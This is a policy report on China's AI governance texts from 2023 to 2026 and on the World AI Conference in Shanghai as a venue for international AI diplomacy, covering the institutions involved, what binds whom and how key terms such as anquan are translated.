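# China's positions on AI governance and the World AI Conference in Shanghai as a forum for international AI safety talks

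## What the Shanghai conference is and how to read Chinese policy texts

Chinese ministries and the Shanghai city government have held the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai every year since 2018. It began as an industry fair, but since 2024 the Chinese government has also used it to present its position on AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions through which states might manage AI together. China first set out that position in general terms in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and has extended it at the conference each summer since. Chinese officials hold that AI must stay under human control, that the United Nations should be at the centre of international rule-making, and that developing countries should have a larger share of the technology and more say in decisions about it. On 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened, 29 states signed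 the founding agreement of a new body to serve these aims, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

The documents behind this position are hard to interpret in English for two reasons. Their force varies greatly, from a treaty down to a proposal by a single government, but their wording is often much the same. Several key terms, above all *anquan*, also gain or lose a meaning in translation.

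### From industry fair to diplomatic meeting

The first WAIC opened on 17 September 2018 and lasted three days. USITO's *China's top leadership endorses artificial intelligence* (2018), a notice from an American technology trade association, lists seven hosts: the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency; the Ministry of Science and Technology; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT); the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet; the national academies of sciences and of engineering; and the Shanghai government. The Foreign Ministry was not a host. More than 200 companies took part, and experts came from nearly 40 countries and regions.

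Xi Jinping, China's president and the head of its ruling Communist Party, sent a letter that was read out by Li Qiang, then the Party secretary of Shanghai. The Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's *President Xi Jinping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018) reports that Xi wrote that AI raised new issues of law, security, employment, ethics and government, and that countries should explore them together. Governance was a theme from the start, but a minor one. China Daily's *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025), a promotional history in a state newspaper, highlights three things from later years: a stage conversation between Jack Ma and Elon Musk in 2019, a largely online edition in 2020, and a focus on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) in 2023.

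In 2024 the organisers renamed the event the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. UNIDO (2024), the UN's industrial development agency, listed nine hosts, starting with the Foreign Ministry. The Ministry of Education and the China Association for Science and Technology had joined, and the Academy of Engineering had dropped out. Li Qiang, by then premier, gave the opening speech in 2024 and 2025, and Xi came in person for the first time in 2026. Each of these three editions also produced a general text on governance, which was a declaration in 2024, an action plan in 2025 and a chair's statement in 2026.

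The fair has also grown, and Shanghai still uses WAIC in large part to attract investment. China Daily counted more than 800 exhibiting companies in 2025. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports more than 1,100 a year later. It also reports that companies and officials signed agreements at the closing ceremony for 32 AI projects in the city, worth more than 40.9 billion yuan (about $6 billion).

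### The parts of the event and who attends them

The conference opens with a ceremony for political leaders and invited guests, where China's leaders make their announcements. About 1,000 people attended in 2024, including the president of Brazil's Supreme Court and the head of the New Development Bank, the lender that the BRICS countries set up. In 2026 the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand and the UN secretary-general attended.

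The High-Level Meeting is a separate session for government delegations and international organisations. China's science minister, Yin Hejun, chaired it in 2025, and an executive vice minister of foreign affairs and the mayor of Shanghai gave the opening remarks, according to *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* (2025), an account by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. More than 40 countries and organisations sent high-level representatives that year, and about 80 attended in 2026.

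Most of the discussion happens in the forums, which numbered nearly 160 in 2026. Universities, companies, UN agencies and non-profit groups organise many of them, often together. *From Consensus to Action* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), announced a session on "possible pathways" for global governance, with Huawei as co-organiser and the UN Development Programme's China office among the supporters. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reports that the Beijing organisation, which works on AI safety, held a forum the same year whose speakers included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology. Speakers at such sessions give their own views, so a professor's warning about dangerous AI at a WAIC forum is evidence of what Chinese experts think and feel free to say in public,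 but it does not commit the government.

The conference also has an exhibition, which draws the general public, start-ups, buyers and investors. At the 2026 event, crowds gathered around humanoid robots in the expo hall while the leaders spoke in a separate building across the street, according to Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America. DigiChina published the account in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a set of expert comments on the event.

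China Daily reported 1,572 guests from 73 countries and regions at the 2025 conference, while WIPO reported more than 1,200 participants from over 40. The organisers' categories (guests, experts, official representatives) vary between accounts, so attendance figures are a poor measure of diplomatic support.

### Who speaks for China

In China the Communist Party stands above the state, and Party commissions, which are committees of senior leaders, give ministries their political direction. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, describes this system in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the May 2026 summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. He writes that the top bodies matter for direction and approval but are seldom involved in the detail of regulation. A speech by Xi therefore contains much guidance on which rules to write but few actual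 rules.

The Foreign Ministry handles AI diplomacy, which its Department of Arms Control coordinates. The department's head, Sun Xiaobo, holds the title of Coordinator for AI Affairs. He presented the 2026 conference to the press and spoke mainly about international cooperation and help for developing countries (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

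The NDRC's role is harder to see from outside. Sheehan writes that the leadership asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries after the release of ChatGPT, but that nobody announced this role and he cannot confirm how it works. Public evidence supports his account. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has appeared second among the signatories of key regulations, and it leads the "AI Plus" programme to spread AI through the economy. Zhou Haibing, an NDRC deputy head, also announced the 2026 conference, according to Xinhua's *China to host 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai in July* (2026). Sheehan was told that the NDRC also oversees the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of existing institutes that is China's nearest equivalent to a national AI safety institute.

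Binding rules come mainly from the CAC, which is also the office of a Party commission on cyberspace. It has regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and it requires developers to register and test models before offering them to the public. For most of the time it has regulated AI, its concern has been political content. It mostly deals with domestic matters, and Sheehan doubts it has much experience talking to foreign officials.

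MIIT handles AI in industry, and institutes under it do much of the technical testing and standard-setting. The Ministry of Science and Technology wrote early AI plans and ethics principles. Since a reorganisation in 2023, it has served as the office of a Party commission on science and technology, and it now advises the leadership more than it regulates.

Under this division of labour, no Chinese body has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the planned talks between China and the United States. The analysis finds a similar weakness in the United States.

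### Kinds of text and whom they bind

Six kinds of document recur in this field, and only treaties create legal obligations between states. The political weight of the others depends on how many governments have endorsed them and how precise their promises are. The table lists the six kinds from strongest to weakest.

| Kind of text | What it is | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | A written agreement between states under international law | The states that become parties to it | The WAICO agreement (2026) |
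| UN General Assembly resolution | A recommendation that member states adopt by vote or consensus | No state in law; it carries the political weight of those that backed it | The resolution on AI capacity-building (2024) |
| Declaration | A statement of principles from a conference or a group of states | No one in law; politically, the states that endorse it | The Shanghai Declaration (2024) |
| Action plan | A list of steps that the issuer proposes or intends to take | No other state; politically, the issuer | The Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025) |
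| Chair's statement | The host's summary of a meeting | No participant | The statement of WAIC 2026 |
| Initiative | One government's proposal to the others | No one | The Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) |

Many treaties bind a state only after it has ratified them at home, so even a signature is often only the first step. A document's title can also overstate its weight. UNIDO's account of the Shanghai Declaration mentions its release at the opening ceremony but no signature by any state, so in practice the declaration ranks little higher than a chair's statement. Concordia AI noted in its *World AI Conference Recap* that the 2025 action plan had detailed safety proposals but that its implementation "remains unclear".

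The wording of a chair's statement can wrongly suggest that everyone at the conference agreed to it. The 2026 text, available in English in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), begins with what "the Conference" noted and recognised, followed by a long series of "we should" sentences. Its opening lists the leaders present and mentions representatives from more than 100 countries and international organisations. None of them signed the statement, and their attendance does not prove that they agreed with its fifteen points.

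Under the domestic draft standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company had to check its service against every requirement before applying to launch it. The draft came from TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC. Nothing issued at WAIC places a comparable duty on companies in China.

### The recurring vocabulary

Chinese official texts often repeat set phrases. At WAIC in 2024, Premier Li suggested deeper innovation cooperation, inclusive development and stronger collaborative governance, according to China's State Council (2024). The same three items formed the agenda of the High-Level Meeting in 2025, and in July 2026 the news agency Anadolu listed them as the goals of WAICO. A repeated phrase mostly signals continuity, so readers tend to learn more from phrases that are missing or new.

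*Anquan* (安全) means both safety, the avoidance of accidents and unforeseen harm, and security, the protection against deliberate attack or abuse. The official English version of the 2026 chair's statement translates *anquan fengxian* in the seventh point as "security risks", which suggests hackers, spies and terrorists. "Safety risks" would seem to refer to faulty or uncontrollable systems. In the eighth point, the official version translates *anquan* as "safe", in "safe deployment". An author's own English translation doesn't settle which meaning is intended either. TC260 used "security requirements" in the English title of its standard, but translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology changed this to "safety", explaining that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. The newsletter ChinAI uses "safety/security" to avoid choosing,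 as in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

*Anquan* also has a political sense. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points to standards under which developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first on the list. On this reading, Western analysts who see Chinese and international views of AI safety converging have misread a programme of information control. Sheehan, one of the analysts it criticises, agrees that political content was the CAC's main concern for years, but notes that over roughly the past two years the CAC and its subordinate bodies have also taken up AI-enabled cyber attacks and loss of human control. The evidence on the two sides is compatible, because *anquan* has acquired the newer meaning while keeping the older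 one. Only the context shows which is meant.

"Controllable" (*kekong*) is nearly as ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina collection, notes that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (*shikong*) is narrower, and she takes it to mean the risk that AI systems themselves go wrong.

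"Development and security" is a fixed pair in which "security" translates *anquan*. It expresses the view that a government should pursue growth and *anquan* together and sacrifice neither. Translation can lose this balance. In the Chinese text of his 2026 speech, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Xi, 2026), Xi said that China gives development and *anquan* equal weight. The official English version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), renders this as "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". It translates *anquan* as two words and no longer presents development as an equal goal. Someone who read only the English would think the speech was more cautious than it was.

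"True multilateralism" means rule-making in which all states take part as equals, with the UN at the centre. Chinese diplomats add "true" as a criticism of groupings of selected states, especially those led by the United States and its allies.

"Capacity-building" is training, computing access and technical help for countries with little AI industry. One example is a workshop that China and the UN held in Shanghai in September 2024 for officials and experts from nearly 40 countries. Western governments would usually class capacity-building as development aid, but in Chinese texts it is a central part of AI governance, and in the 2026 statement the chair asks for it to have a prominent place in that field. It is meant for the "Global South", the developing countries as a political group. China counts itself a member, but Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, considers that claim increasingly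 strained as the country's economic power grows.

"Open source" (*kaiyuan*) has a looser meaning in Chinese policy texts than in software engineering, where it means that anyone may read, change and reuse the source code. For an AI model, the full equivalent would include the training code and information about the training data. Many developers publish only the weights, the numerical parameters that result from training, which others can download to run the model. The exact term for such a model is "open-weight", but Chinese officials usually call it open source too. Publishing the weights matters for safety because a company can shut down an online service but cannot recall weights that other people have already copied.

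## China's governance texts from 2023 to 2025

Between October 2023 and July 2025, China issued three general texts on how states should govern AI: the Global AI Governance Initiative, the Shanghai Declaration and the Global AI Governance Action Plan. In November 2025 it submitted all three to a UN commission on science and technology, in Chinese and English, along with a shorter 2024 plan on capacity-building. UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025) contains all four texts.

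Much of the wording carries over from one text to the next. The 2025 Action Plan says more about practical cooperation than the earlier texts and is milder about foreign restrictions on technology. The plain demand that AI always remain under human control, which matters for AI safety, appears only in the 2023 text.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) released the text, according to Digital Watch's *China launches global AI governance initiative*. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, links it to three of Xi's broader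 programmes, on development, security and civilisation. *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives* (2023), a briefing from the Japanese think tank Asia Pacific Initiative, also places it in this series and treats it as essential for forecasting China's diplomacy.

China took the text to the United Nations within days. Zhang (2023), in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, asked the secretary-general to circulate it as a General Assembly document. He filed it under five agenda items, ranging from sustainable development to the convention that bans biological weapons. Any member state can have a text circulated this way, so the UN document number does not show that other states endorsed it.

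The Initiative has a short preamble and eleven proposals. On development, its main principle is that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. China also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and barriers created by "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Chinese diplomats use "unilateral coercive measures" for sanctions and similar restrictions imposed without UN approval. The target was evidently the United States, which had just tightened its limits on chip exports to China and, as International Business Times noted, had recently aligned its AI governance framework with Singapore's. The Chinese text is harsher than the official English because it describes the unnamed offenders as acting "maliciously" (*eyi*), a word that the translators left out.

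Two proposals cover the conduct of states and companies abroad. Suppliers of AI products or services to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs. States should also work together to keep terrorists and organised criminals from getting AI. All countries, "especially major countries", should be prudent and responsible with military AI.

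On safety, China proposed a system for testing and assessing AI by level of risk. It said developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. It also said people should be able to review and monitor the technology and trace what it has done. In the last of the eleven proposals, China supported discussions within the UN on setting up an international body to govern AI.

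The Initiative contains very little that an observer could later check. It has no dates or quantities, and it promises only to support discussions about a new international body. Observers could ask whether Chinese suppliers obey the law in the countries where they sell, or whether China has built a risk-based testing system at home, but the text sets no standard for judging the answers. It also has no procedure for a state that thinks another has ignored the Initiative.

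### The Shanghai Declaration, July 2024

The Declaration came out on 4 July 2024, at the first WAIC that was also a diplomatic meeting. *2024 World AI Conference* (2024), in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, presented the event as a step towards carrying out Xi's Initiative. Premier Li Qiang's opening speech made three general suggestions that included some specific requests. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony of 2024 World AI* (2024), he asked for free trade in equipment, data flows across borders, secure supply chains, cheap AI services for small companies and the general public, and an international mechanism open to all countries. Free trade in equipment would help China, which cannot freely buy the most advanced chips.

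The ministry's account names the conference as the issuer. The text is written as a collective promise ("we agree", "we resolve", "we decide") but does not list the people or governments that "we" includes. The English version makes the promises sound firmer than the Chinese does, because where it has "we agree" or "we resolve", the Chinese usually has *women yuan* ("we are willing to").

The Declaration has five parts, on development, safety, governance, public participation and social well-being. It adds several subjects missing from the Initiative, including AI's effect on jobs, care for the elderly and public consultation on AI policy. The part on safety first stresses data security and privacy. It then recognises a need for stronger regulation and encourages each country to set up risk-based testing and ethical review suited to its own conditions. It says industries should write more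 flexible rules for themselves. It also covers hacking, disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists and criminals.

The Declaration supports a global governance mechanism with the UN as "the main channel" and more of a voice for developing countries. It also calls for parties to share their methods for testing and certifying AI, but it has no signatories. It sets no deadlines and ends by saying that everything depends on "positive responses" from governments, scientists and industry.

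Twelve weeks later, on 27 September 2024, China issued the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. The plan committed the Chinese government to hold ten AI workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. This commitment is small, but it is more definite than those in the three general texts, where no single clause includes a number, a date and a responsible government.

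### The Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025

The Action Plan was published on 26 July 2025, the opening day of that year's WAIC. Sources differ on who was behind it. The introduction to the official text names the conference as the publisher. *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (China Daily, 2025) says the conference "adopted" the plan, which suggests a vote. *A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025), an opinion article in the same newspaper, says China and "global partners" jointly initiated it. The plan names no partners and has no signatures or record of a vote. It is therefore safer to describe it as China's own plan, as ANSI, the body that coordinates technical standards in the United States, did in *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025).

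Four of the thirteen points are about spreading the use of AI. Point 1 is a general appeal to governments, companies and researchers to build digital infrastructure and adopt the technology. Point 2 favours bold experiments, friendly policies for innovation and fewer barriers to technology. Point 3 covers uses in industries from manufacturing and farming to self-driving cars. Under point 9, governments should lead by using reliable AI in health care, education and transport, and should regularly assess the safety of the systems they use.

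Points 4 to 7 deal with what AI development needs. Point 4 covers electricity, networks, data centres and common standards for computing power. Point 5 promotes open-source communities, and point 6 promotes lawful data flows and shared datasets. Point 7 proposes joint standards for AI's energy and water use, as well as low-power chips and more efficient algorithms.

The remaining points concern rules and cooperation. Point 8 assigns technical standards to existing organisations such as the International Telecommunication Union, with a strong role for industry. Point 11 supports the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024, and an early start for a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI. Point 12 covers capacity-building, and point 13 encourages companies, think tanks and researchers from different countries to keep talking.

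Point 10 of the plan covers safety and contains most of the parts a working safety system would need. Under it, governments and developers should assess risks promptly and prepare measures against them. They should also explore "categorized and tiered management", in which officials sort AI systems by type and level of risk and apply stricter rules to the more dangerous ones. A system of tests would supply the evidence for this sorting. For cases where prevention fails, the plan proposes sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies. It also covers the security of training data, standards for secure development, research on making models easier to interpret, and records that make AI services traceable.

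The plan lacks the details that would turn these parts into obligations. It has no thresholds, meaning test results or levels of capability at which a developer would have to add safeguards, ask for permission or stop. It sets no deadline for the tests or the emergency arrangements, and it makes no organisation responsible for them. It also describes the dangers only in general terms. Point 10 mentions "misuse and abuse" but not biological weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control. Two governments could therefore both claim to be following the plan while one screens chatbots for forbidden political content and the other tests whether a model helps its users to make a weapon.

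Point 5 also includes technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. Point 12 proposes platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments, through which one country could accept the results of tests done in another. This may be the most useful safety idea in the plan, since it would require governments to agree on what they test and how. The plan lists it among ways to help developing countries and gives no further detail.

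An observer can check somewhat more in this plan than in the earlier texts, such as whether the joint laboratories, recognition platforms, energy standards and two UN bodies exist. But the plan sets no numerical targets, so China could report progress with a single joint laboratory.

### Four clauses across the three texts

The table follows four subjects through the official English versions.

| Subject | Initiative (2023) | Declaration (2024) | Action Plan (2025) |
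|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Developers should ensure that AI always remains under human control | Humans decide and supervise where AI helps to manage AI risks; AI should be controllable | AI should be controllable |
| Sovereignty | Suppliers should respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws; no interference in internal affairs | Suppliers should obey local laws and respect local systems, traditions and values; "sovereignty" does not appear | Respect for sovereignty is a general principle; no duty on suppliers |
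| Technology barriers | Opposition to exclusive groups, monopolies and unilateral coercive measures | Countries should avoid technical barriers | Countries should reduce and remove barriers; "non-sensitive" technology should flow freely |
| Developing countries | More representation and voice; equal rights; cooperation and assistance | More representation and voice; equal rights; fair distribution of infrastructure | A list of practical help from leading AI countries; no mention of voice or equal rights |

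The clause on human control grew weaker each time. In 2023 it was a duty of developers and applied to AI in general. A year later, human decision-making and supervision were only a condition for using AI tools against AI risks. The Action Plan mentions only "controllability", which is more ambiguous. Li Qiang stated the idea of human control plainly on the day the plan came out, so the weaker wording does not show that China's leaders had given it up.

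The English versions also translate *anquanxing*, a word used in all three Chinese texts, in two ways. In 2023 China wanted AI to be "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", while in 2024 and 2025 the first aim was "safety". An English reader might mistake this change in translation for a move from national security towards the concerns of safety researchers.

The Declaration dropped the word "sovereignty", and the Action Plan restored it as a principle but did not restore the practical rule that a company selling AI abroad must obey local law. The Action Plan also omits disinformation, terrorism and interference in other countries' affairs, all of which appear in the Initiative. Neither Shanghai text mentions military AI. China has not explained these gaps, but they may reflect the setting, since WAIC is largely a trade fair and its texts are about development and cooperation.

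China's accusations about technology barriers in 2023 gave way to a general wish for fewer barriers, without blaming anyone. The Action Plan's use of the word "non-sensitive" also implies that states may withhold some technology. The plan does not define the term, so both the United States and China could use it to defend their own controls.

Help for developing countries expanded more than any other subject between the Initiative and the Action Plan. The Initiative has one proposal on it, while the Action Plan covers it in all of point 12 and part of point 4, with examples that include joint laboratories, training courses and datasets. The Action Plan omits the Initiative's demand for more representation and its phrase about equal rights, opportunities and rules. The text's focus therefore moved from developing countries' say in the rules to the equipment and training they would receive.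 China continued to pursue the political demand outside the text. On the day it released the Action Plan, it also proposed a new world AI cooperation organisation, which became WAICO a year later.

### Li Qiang's 2025 speech and the American plan

Li's 2025 opening speech was more pointed than the plan. According to China Daily, he named three risks that had caused widespread concern: machine hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), deepfakes and the proliferation of AI. He called for more agreement in society on how to balance development and *anquan*, and described global governance as fragmented. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025) reports that he wanted a global framework soon and said technology must remain a tool that humans control. He also offered to share China's experience and products, especially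 with the Global South.

Li's speech gave prominence to the complaint about foreign restrictions, which the plan had toned down. The National's *China proposes global AI co-operation organisation* (2025) reports that Li said a few countries and companies held the key resources, and that monopolies and controls would make AI an "exclusive game". Deccan Herald's *China's Premier Li proposes global Artificial Intelligence cooperation organisation* (2025) reports that he also mentioned a shortage of AI chips and limits on the exchange of talent. He did not name the United States. Keeping the stronger complaint for the speech makes sense if China wanted other governments to be able to welcome the plan without taking its side in the dispute over chips.

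Three days earlier, on 23 July, the Trump administration had published its AI Action Plan, and journalists compared the two. Reuters' *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation* described China as presenting itself as an alternative to the United States, whose plan aimed to expand AI exports to allies and preserve the American lead over China. Sobhan (2025), in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*, contrasted Li's appeal for common rules with Trump's plans to cut regulation.

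The American plan openly aims to win, while the Chinese plan is addressed to all states, but this contrast is easy to overstate. The Chinese plan was probably not a reply to the American one, since China had held WAIC every or nearly every summer for years and its officials are unlikely to have drafted thirteen points in three days. The two documents also overlap in substance. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, groups the American measures under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The first two also take up much of the Chinese plan. Each government also hoped that other countries would build on its technology, though Washington described this as exporting to allies and Beijing as sharing a public good.

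### How well two readings fit the wording

Supporters see the three texts as an early and consistent offer of rules that any state could accept. In the state newspaper Global Times (2025), Song Yizhe, an academic at the University of Surrey, praised China's "open and cooperative approach" and said it brought certainty to AI governance. The wording of the texts gives this view good support. The Initiative grants equal rights to countries whatever their social system, and none of the texts makes cooperation depend on a country's form of government or its alliances. All three favour a role for the UN, where every state has a seat. China also released the Initiative two weeks before the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, rather than waiting for others to set the agenda.

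"Early" needs some qualification, because the OECD and UNESCO had adopted principles on AI before 2023. "Consistent" fits the broad themes better than the details, given what happened to the clauses on human control and on suppliers. "Rules" is the weakest word in the favourable reading. A rule sets out what someone must do and allows others to see whether they have done it. Most of these clauses state an aim and leave each country to decide what would meet it. A government that agreed with every line of the Action Plan would also have no text to sign, and agreeing would give it no claim on China.

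Critics interpret the texts in light of China's interests. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, observed that the Initiative's support for developing countries could bring China economic gains and strengthen its leadership among them. A harsher criticism is that the texts consist of broad principles that require no sacrifice from China, and that the only sharp demand in them is for an end to American export controls.

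This describes the Initiative quite well. Its clauses on exclusive groups and coercive measures are its most forceful, and they match China's main grievance. The description fits the Action Plan less well, since that text allows for sensitive technology and contains no accusations. The objection was awkward for China even in 2023, because in August of that year it had begun to restrict exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. A ban on disrupting the AI supply chain, read literally, would apply to both governments.

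The principles would constrain China if they were enforced. Chinese AI developers would face a demanding standard if they had to ensure human control of every system, and the clause against manipulating foreign opinion would restrict Chinese agencies as much as any others. But nobody can enforce these clauses. No outside body checks whether China complies, and no state loses anything by breaking them. The same is true of most international declarations on AI, including Western ones, so all such texts deserve little weight until there is evidence of what followed.

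### The first year under the Action Plan

The fullest account of what followed is the Fudan report, which came out for a forum at WAIC in July 2026. Yao and the rest of the team work at the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which promotes the same agenda as the plan, so the report is not an independent evaluation. WIPO listed a centre with almost the same name among the results of the 2025 conference, and it is very probably the same one. The report is therefore useful as a list of what supporters of the plan count as success, and its gaps are informative because the team had a strong incentive to fill them.

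The clearest result is Mazu, a weather-warning system that the China Meteorological Administration offers to other countries. It can save lives in places with poor forecasting. By April 2026, Yao writes, it was running in seven countries, including Pakistan and Solomon Islands. More than 40 countries used its cloud services, and people from 89 countries and regions had received training. These figures come from the Chinese side, but the governments concerned could confirm or deny them.

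The Chinese government held its third AI capacity-building workshop in Shanghai in October 2025, for 38 participants from 21 countries. The report has no total showing whether China met its target of ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. Other courses may count towards the target, so the fact that this workshop was only the third in its series does not prove that China fell short.

Companies did much of the rest. Tencent announced a cloud region in Saudi Arabia worth more than $150 million, Alibaba opened a second data centre in Dubai, and Huawei agreed with Peru's government to train 20,000 young people. In Uganda, a local team used one of Alibaba's open models to build a system that covers 31 Ugandan languages. Such projects may well help these countries, but companies also build data centres to win customers, and the report offers no evidence that the projects depended on the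 plan. Some of its examples predate the plan, including the 2024 UN resolution on capacity-building, which it lists among the advances since the plan, and an AI model for power grids that China's State Grid released in December 2024.

Yao is franker about these limits than Chinese officials usually are. The report concedes that some platforms and projects have not yet been shown to work in practice. It also argues that cooperation should go beyond buying equipment, getting access to platforms and attending short courses, because these can leave poorer countries dependent on foreign suppliers. By that standard, much of the first year's list would count only as a beginning.

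The report lists few measures on AI safety. China and the Southeast Asian states agreed to work towards an AI safety network, which would evaluate algorithms, warn of risks from models, detect deepfakes and coordinate emergency responses. China and African countries agreed to exchange views on risks and safety standards. The network is the closest of these to what point 10 proposes, but the report describes only an agreement to start it and no results so far. It also doesn't mention any platform on which countries recognise one another's safety tests. Yao presents the shift towards development as a worldwide trend and criticises Western governments for playing down safety, but in the report's own account of China's first year, weather warnings, cloud services and training far outnumber AI safety measures.

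## The 2026 conference: Xi Jinping's speech and the chair's statement

The 2026 conference ran from 17 to 20 July and was the first that Xi attended in person. Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang, fellow members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, also attended, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers Hun Manet of Cambodia and Anutin Charnvirakul of Thailand, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also spoke at the opening. The ministry summarizes their four speeches together, with the guests commending China and echoing Xi's proposals, so a reader cannot tell who endorsed what.

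The Shanghai Municipal Government counted official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, and 1,568 experts, including 432 foreign speakers and 11 winners of a Turing Award, Nobel Prize or Fields Medal. For the general public, China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports more than 400,000 on-site visitors, while the notes to Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026) mention about 200,000 tickets. Both could be right if many people came on more than one day.

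Elon Musk, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had all spoken at the conference in earlier years, but none of them came in 2026 (Thome 2026, *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*). Other Western scientists still took part, including Yoshua Bengio at Concordia AI's forum.

### The theme and its two meanings

The official English theme was "AI Partnership for a Brighter Future". The Chinese theme, in the announcement *2026世界人工智能大会官宣* (2026), was *zhineng huoban, gongchuang weilai* (智能伙伴,共创未来). Thome translates it literally as "Intelligent Partners, Co-Creating the Future". *Zhineng* means "intelligent" but is also shorthand for AI, so the partners could be countries that work together on AI, as the English suggests, or AI systems themselves.

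Xi's speech supports both readings. He said AI should be a symphony of many countries, not one country's solo, and asked how humans should get along with machines once they begin to think. (The official English says "thinking machines", which suggests they already exist.) Rebecca Arcesati, in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, finds in the speech a vision that the leadership has developed over a decade, in which humans collaborate with machine intelligence. But Xi also called AI a "trusted tool", a lesser role than partner. Yao (2026), in *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, a commentary for the state news agency Xinhua, likewise insists that AI remain a tool that serves people.

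### Xi's four observations

Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, calls the speech Xi's most in-depth discussion of AI to date. Arcesati adds that Xi's richest earlier remarks came in study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's leading committee, and that outsiders saw only summaries of them. The government published the full text of this speech in Chinese and English.

Xi began with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop in the United States, where young scholars first proposed the concept of AI. Kaiser Kuo, the host of Sinica Podcast, found it remarkable that Xi credited the United States, given the state of relations between the two countries. Xi then made four observations.

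Xi's first observation was about growth. He said AI was moving from the digital world into the physical one, and he wanted it to upgrade old industries and create new ones. He devoted one sentence to encouraging open source. The second observation, on risk and control, contains the passages that matter most for AI safety.

In the third, Xi said AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations or the uniqueness of national cultures, and that "humanity's common values" should shape the values of AI. Johanna Costigan, writing for DigiChina, applies this principle to Taiwan. Taiwan is trying to depend less on Chinese data and models by building a language model from its own government data, the languages of its ethnic minorities and the traditional characters that mainland China no longer uses. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project, although it fits Xi's words closely.

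Xi's fourth observation, about institutions, was that countries should align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, agree soon on a global framework, and help developing countries so that AI does not create a "new historical injustice". In the English version, countries should "recognize" the important role of the UN. The Chinese phrase, *qieshi fahui*, is stronger and means to put that role into real effect.

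### Control and risk in the Chinese text

In the second observation, Xi said that AI must always be under human control. The 2023 Initiative had made the same demand, but the Shanghai texts of 2024 and 2025 weakened it. The Initiative made it a duty of developers, whereas Xi's sentence has no subject in Chinese, and the translators supplied "we". They also made one commitment firmer by writing that "we should put in place" laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Chinese phrase, *tuidong goujian* (推动构建), is closer to "promote the building of".

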